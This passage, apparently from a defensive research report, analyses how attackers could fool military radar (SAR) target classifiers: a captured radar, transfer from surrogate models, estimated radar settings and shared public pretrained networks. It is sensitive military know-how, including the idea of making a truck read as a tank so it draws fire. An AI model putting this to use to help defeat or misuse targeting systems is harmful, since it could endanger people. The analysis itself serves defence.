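How much these checks help depends on the attacker's goal. Hiding a tank for weeks requires repeated success, but if the attacker wants a truck reported as a tank so that it draws fire, one wrong answer at the right moment may be enough.

### Could the attacker know more than this?

An attacker seems weak largely because he doesn't know the system, but he may learn about it. A captured radar with its software would give him the victim model, the scaling and cropping rules and the image-formation method. He could also point the radar at his own vehicles and test reflectors on them, which no surrogate model allows. Such a capture would be the operator's most serious loss, because it would remove the attacker's physical uncertainties as well as his digital ones.

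If an attacker captured the model, the operator could retrain the classifier. The captured model would then be a surrogate trained on much of the same data as the new one. On SAMPLE, PGD attacks computed on a ResNet-34 fooled a ResNet-18 trained on the same images little more than half as often as attacks computed on the ResNet-18 itself. Retraining might bring a comparable drop, but nobody has measured transfer from an old version of a radar classifier to its replacement. Retraining would not change what the attacker knows about the radar.

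An attacker may be able to work out the radar's settings without capturing a system. *SAIPAS*, like an outside attacker, did not have all of them. It took the frequency, bandwidth and distance from MSTAR's published data, but had to estimate the pulse length, the aircraft's speed and other settings from comparable radars. The simulation worked with these estimates, though they were not checked against a real flight.

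Public pretrained models could help an attacker, much as a supplier that sells similar classifiers to several armed forces could. Radar training data are scarce, so a developer may take a published network trained on photographs or radar images and adapt it to a list of vehicles. An attacker who guesses which network the developer started from can adapt his own copy. The two classifiers might then share many of the features in their early layers, which some radar attacks already target. It is unknown how much this raises transfer between radar classifiers. An operator could find out by adapting two copies of the same public model to separate data, then testing how often attacks made on one copy fool the other.

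Except for a captured radar, these openings mainly help the attacker learn more about the classifier. He can't learn from them when the next radar will pass, from which side, or whether someone will compare its image with a photograph.
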